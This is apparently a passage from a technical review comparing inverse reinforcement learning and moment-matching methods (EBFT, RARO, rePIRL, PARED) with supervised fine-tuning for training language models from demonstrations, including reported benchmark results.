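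The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On translation, EBFT scored 0.725 on a standard quality measure and SFT scored 0.717, and the two tied when a scorer picked the best of 16 attempts. On raw code without questions, where unit tests are unavailable, EBFT raised accuracy from 50.4% to 54.8%, although its next-token loss and feature mismatch were almost the same as SFT's.

A feature network with random weights did only slightly worse than the pretrained one, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better. Omitting the rescaling hurt performance much more.

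Kernel rewards have reappeared too. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) addresses models that can state a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it, which is a problem when they simulate survey respondents. Scoring a whole group of answers by its distance from the target gives every answer the same reward, so a method that compares answers within the group gets no training signal. The paper instead uses the witness function of the maximum mean discrepancy, which gives an answer a lower reward if the model produces it too often and a higher one if too rarely. Training on this reward brought the model much closer to target distributions that were not used in training. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same discrepancy on pretrained features to improve models that refine a whole text in steps. The results depend on the kernel's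 width and the choice of features, as they did for robots.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Wulfmeier and colleagues took a cheaper route in 2024 by adapting IQ-Learn, which needs no text from the model. With a squared penalty on the reward, they rewrite its loss as

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the next-token training loss. The expression being squared is the reward implied by the policy and its value function $v$, so $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes large rewards.

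This gave small gains in quality and larger gains in the diversity of answers on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. An update took 196 milliseconds for the smallest model, compared with 189 for next-token training. Adding the model's own text barely changed accuracy on mathematics but increased diversity. GAIL worked on the T5 models only when it started from a fine-tuned one, and it was very hard to stabilise on the newer PaLM 2.

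The implied reward carried some information about quality. Its rank correlation with ROUGE scores on summaries reached 0.65, while the log-probabilities from next-token training were almost uncorrelated with those scores. On mathematics, the implied reward's correlation was only 0.17. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless extract a reward for each token from an ordinary fine-tuned model by comparing the model with a baseline, and improve the model further by training it on that reward.

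Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply IRL to demonstrations that show answers but not the reasoning behind them. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Their method, RARO, lets the model reason freely and trains a critic to pick the expert's answer from a pair or declare a tie. The partition function drops out of the gradient, and the gradient is again the expert's average minus the learner's.

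On Countdown, a number puzzle, RARO solved 54.4% of test problems, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for RL with a checker. On harder mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 57.5%, SFT 42.3% and RL with a checker 66.2%. In poetry, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, and SFT's poem to the expert's 5.9% of the time. RARO's performance depends on its stabilisers. On mathematics with the smallest model, removing the store of old answers reduced its score from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT.

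A critic can also learn to judge style rather than quality of reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text good and all model text bad has this effect. To avoid it, the paper counts the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples.

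### rePIRL and the partition function

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the partition function and, as in guided cost learning, estimate it from the current policy's samples with importance weights. They compute these weights in log space and normalise them within each batch. The learned return here is the sum of per-token rewards.

This prevents numerical overflow but doesn't solve the underlying sampling problem. If the log-weights of two 500-token answers differ by only 0.02 per token, one answer counts about 22,000 times as much as the other, so a single sample can determine the whole estimate. EBFT and moment-matching distillation average features or action values without such weights.

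The practical algorithm also differs from maximum-entropy IRL in using the average reward per token in the reward model's loss and treating the policy's correct answers as additional expert data. In the main experiments, the policy also receives a reward for correct final answers, with 10 to 20 times the weight of the learned reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the demonstrations, which consisted of four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems.

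| Method | 3B model: maths | 3B model: coding | 4B model: maths | 4B model: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RL on correct answers | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Adding the learned reward to RL on correct answers raised scores by 1.8 to 4.3 points and made training take about 1.4 times as long. The smallest gain is fragile, since most of it comes from two more correct answers on a 30-problem competition. In a separate test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone improved substantially on the starting model, so the reward contains useful information. These results don't show the effect of the partition function, because the experiments do not compare rePIRL with a version that matches moments instead.

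### The case for plain fine-tuning

Moment matching may add little to SFT when the data are demonstrations. Theory partly supports this. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning need not get worse with length if the model can represent the expert, and their experiments included language generation. The small effect of online data in Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests also suggests that the benefit is small.

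*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The reward comes from a simple classifier that uses these features, their squares and their products. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, excluding ties.

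| Method | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With plenty of demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than SFT, but it improved a model that had already had SFT. With few demonstrations, PARED alone did better than SFT. Directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked as well as PARED when applied to the starting model, with a win rate of 72.4%, but applying it after SFT reduced the win rate to 73.8%. Matching the expert's features seems to prevent this overshoot. But PARED has information that SFT lacks, because a 27-billion-parameter model supplies the two scores.

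Similar differences make most of the favourable results harder to interpret. Distillation on the student's own text uses the teacher's probabilities for that text. RARO lets the model reason before it answers, while its SFT baseline answers directly. Cai and colleagues also tried SFT on reasoning that the starting model wrote to justify the expert's answers. This scored 48.6% on the harder mathematics, well below RARO's 57.5%, so the extra reasoning tokens alone do not explain the gain.

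EBFT is the strongest counterexample to the objection, because it learns from the same text as SFT and takes its features from the model itself. It has been tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with eight-token continuations. A comparison with equal compute would show how much of its advantage comes from the training objective.
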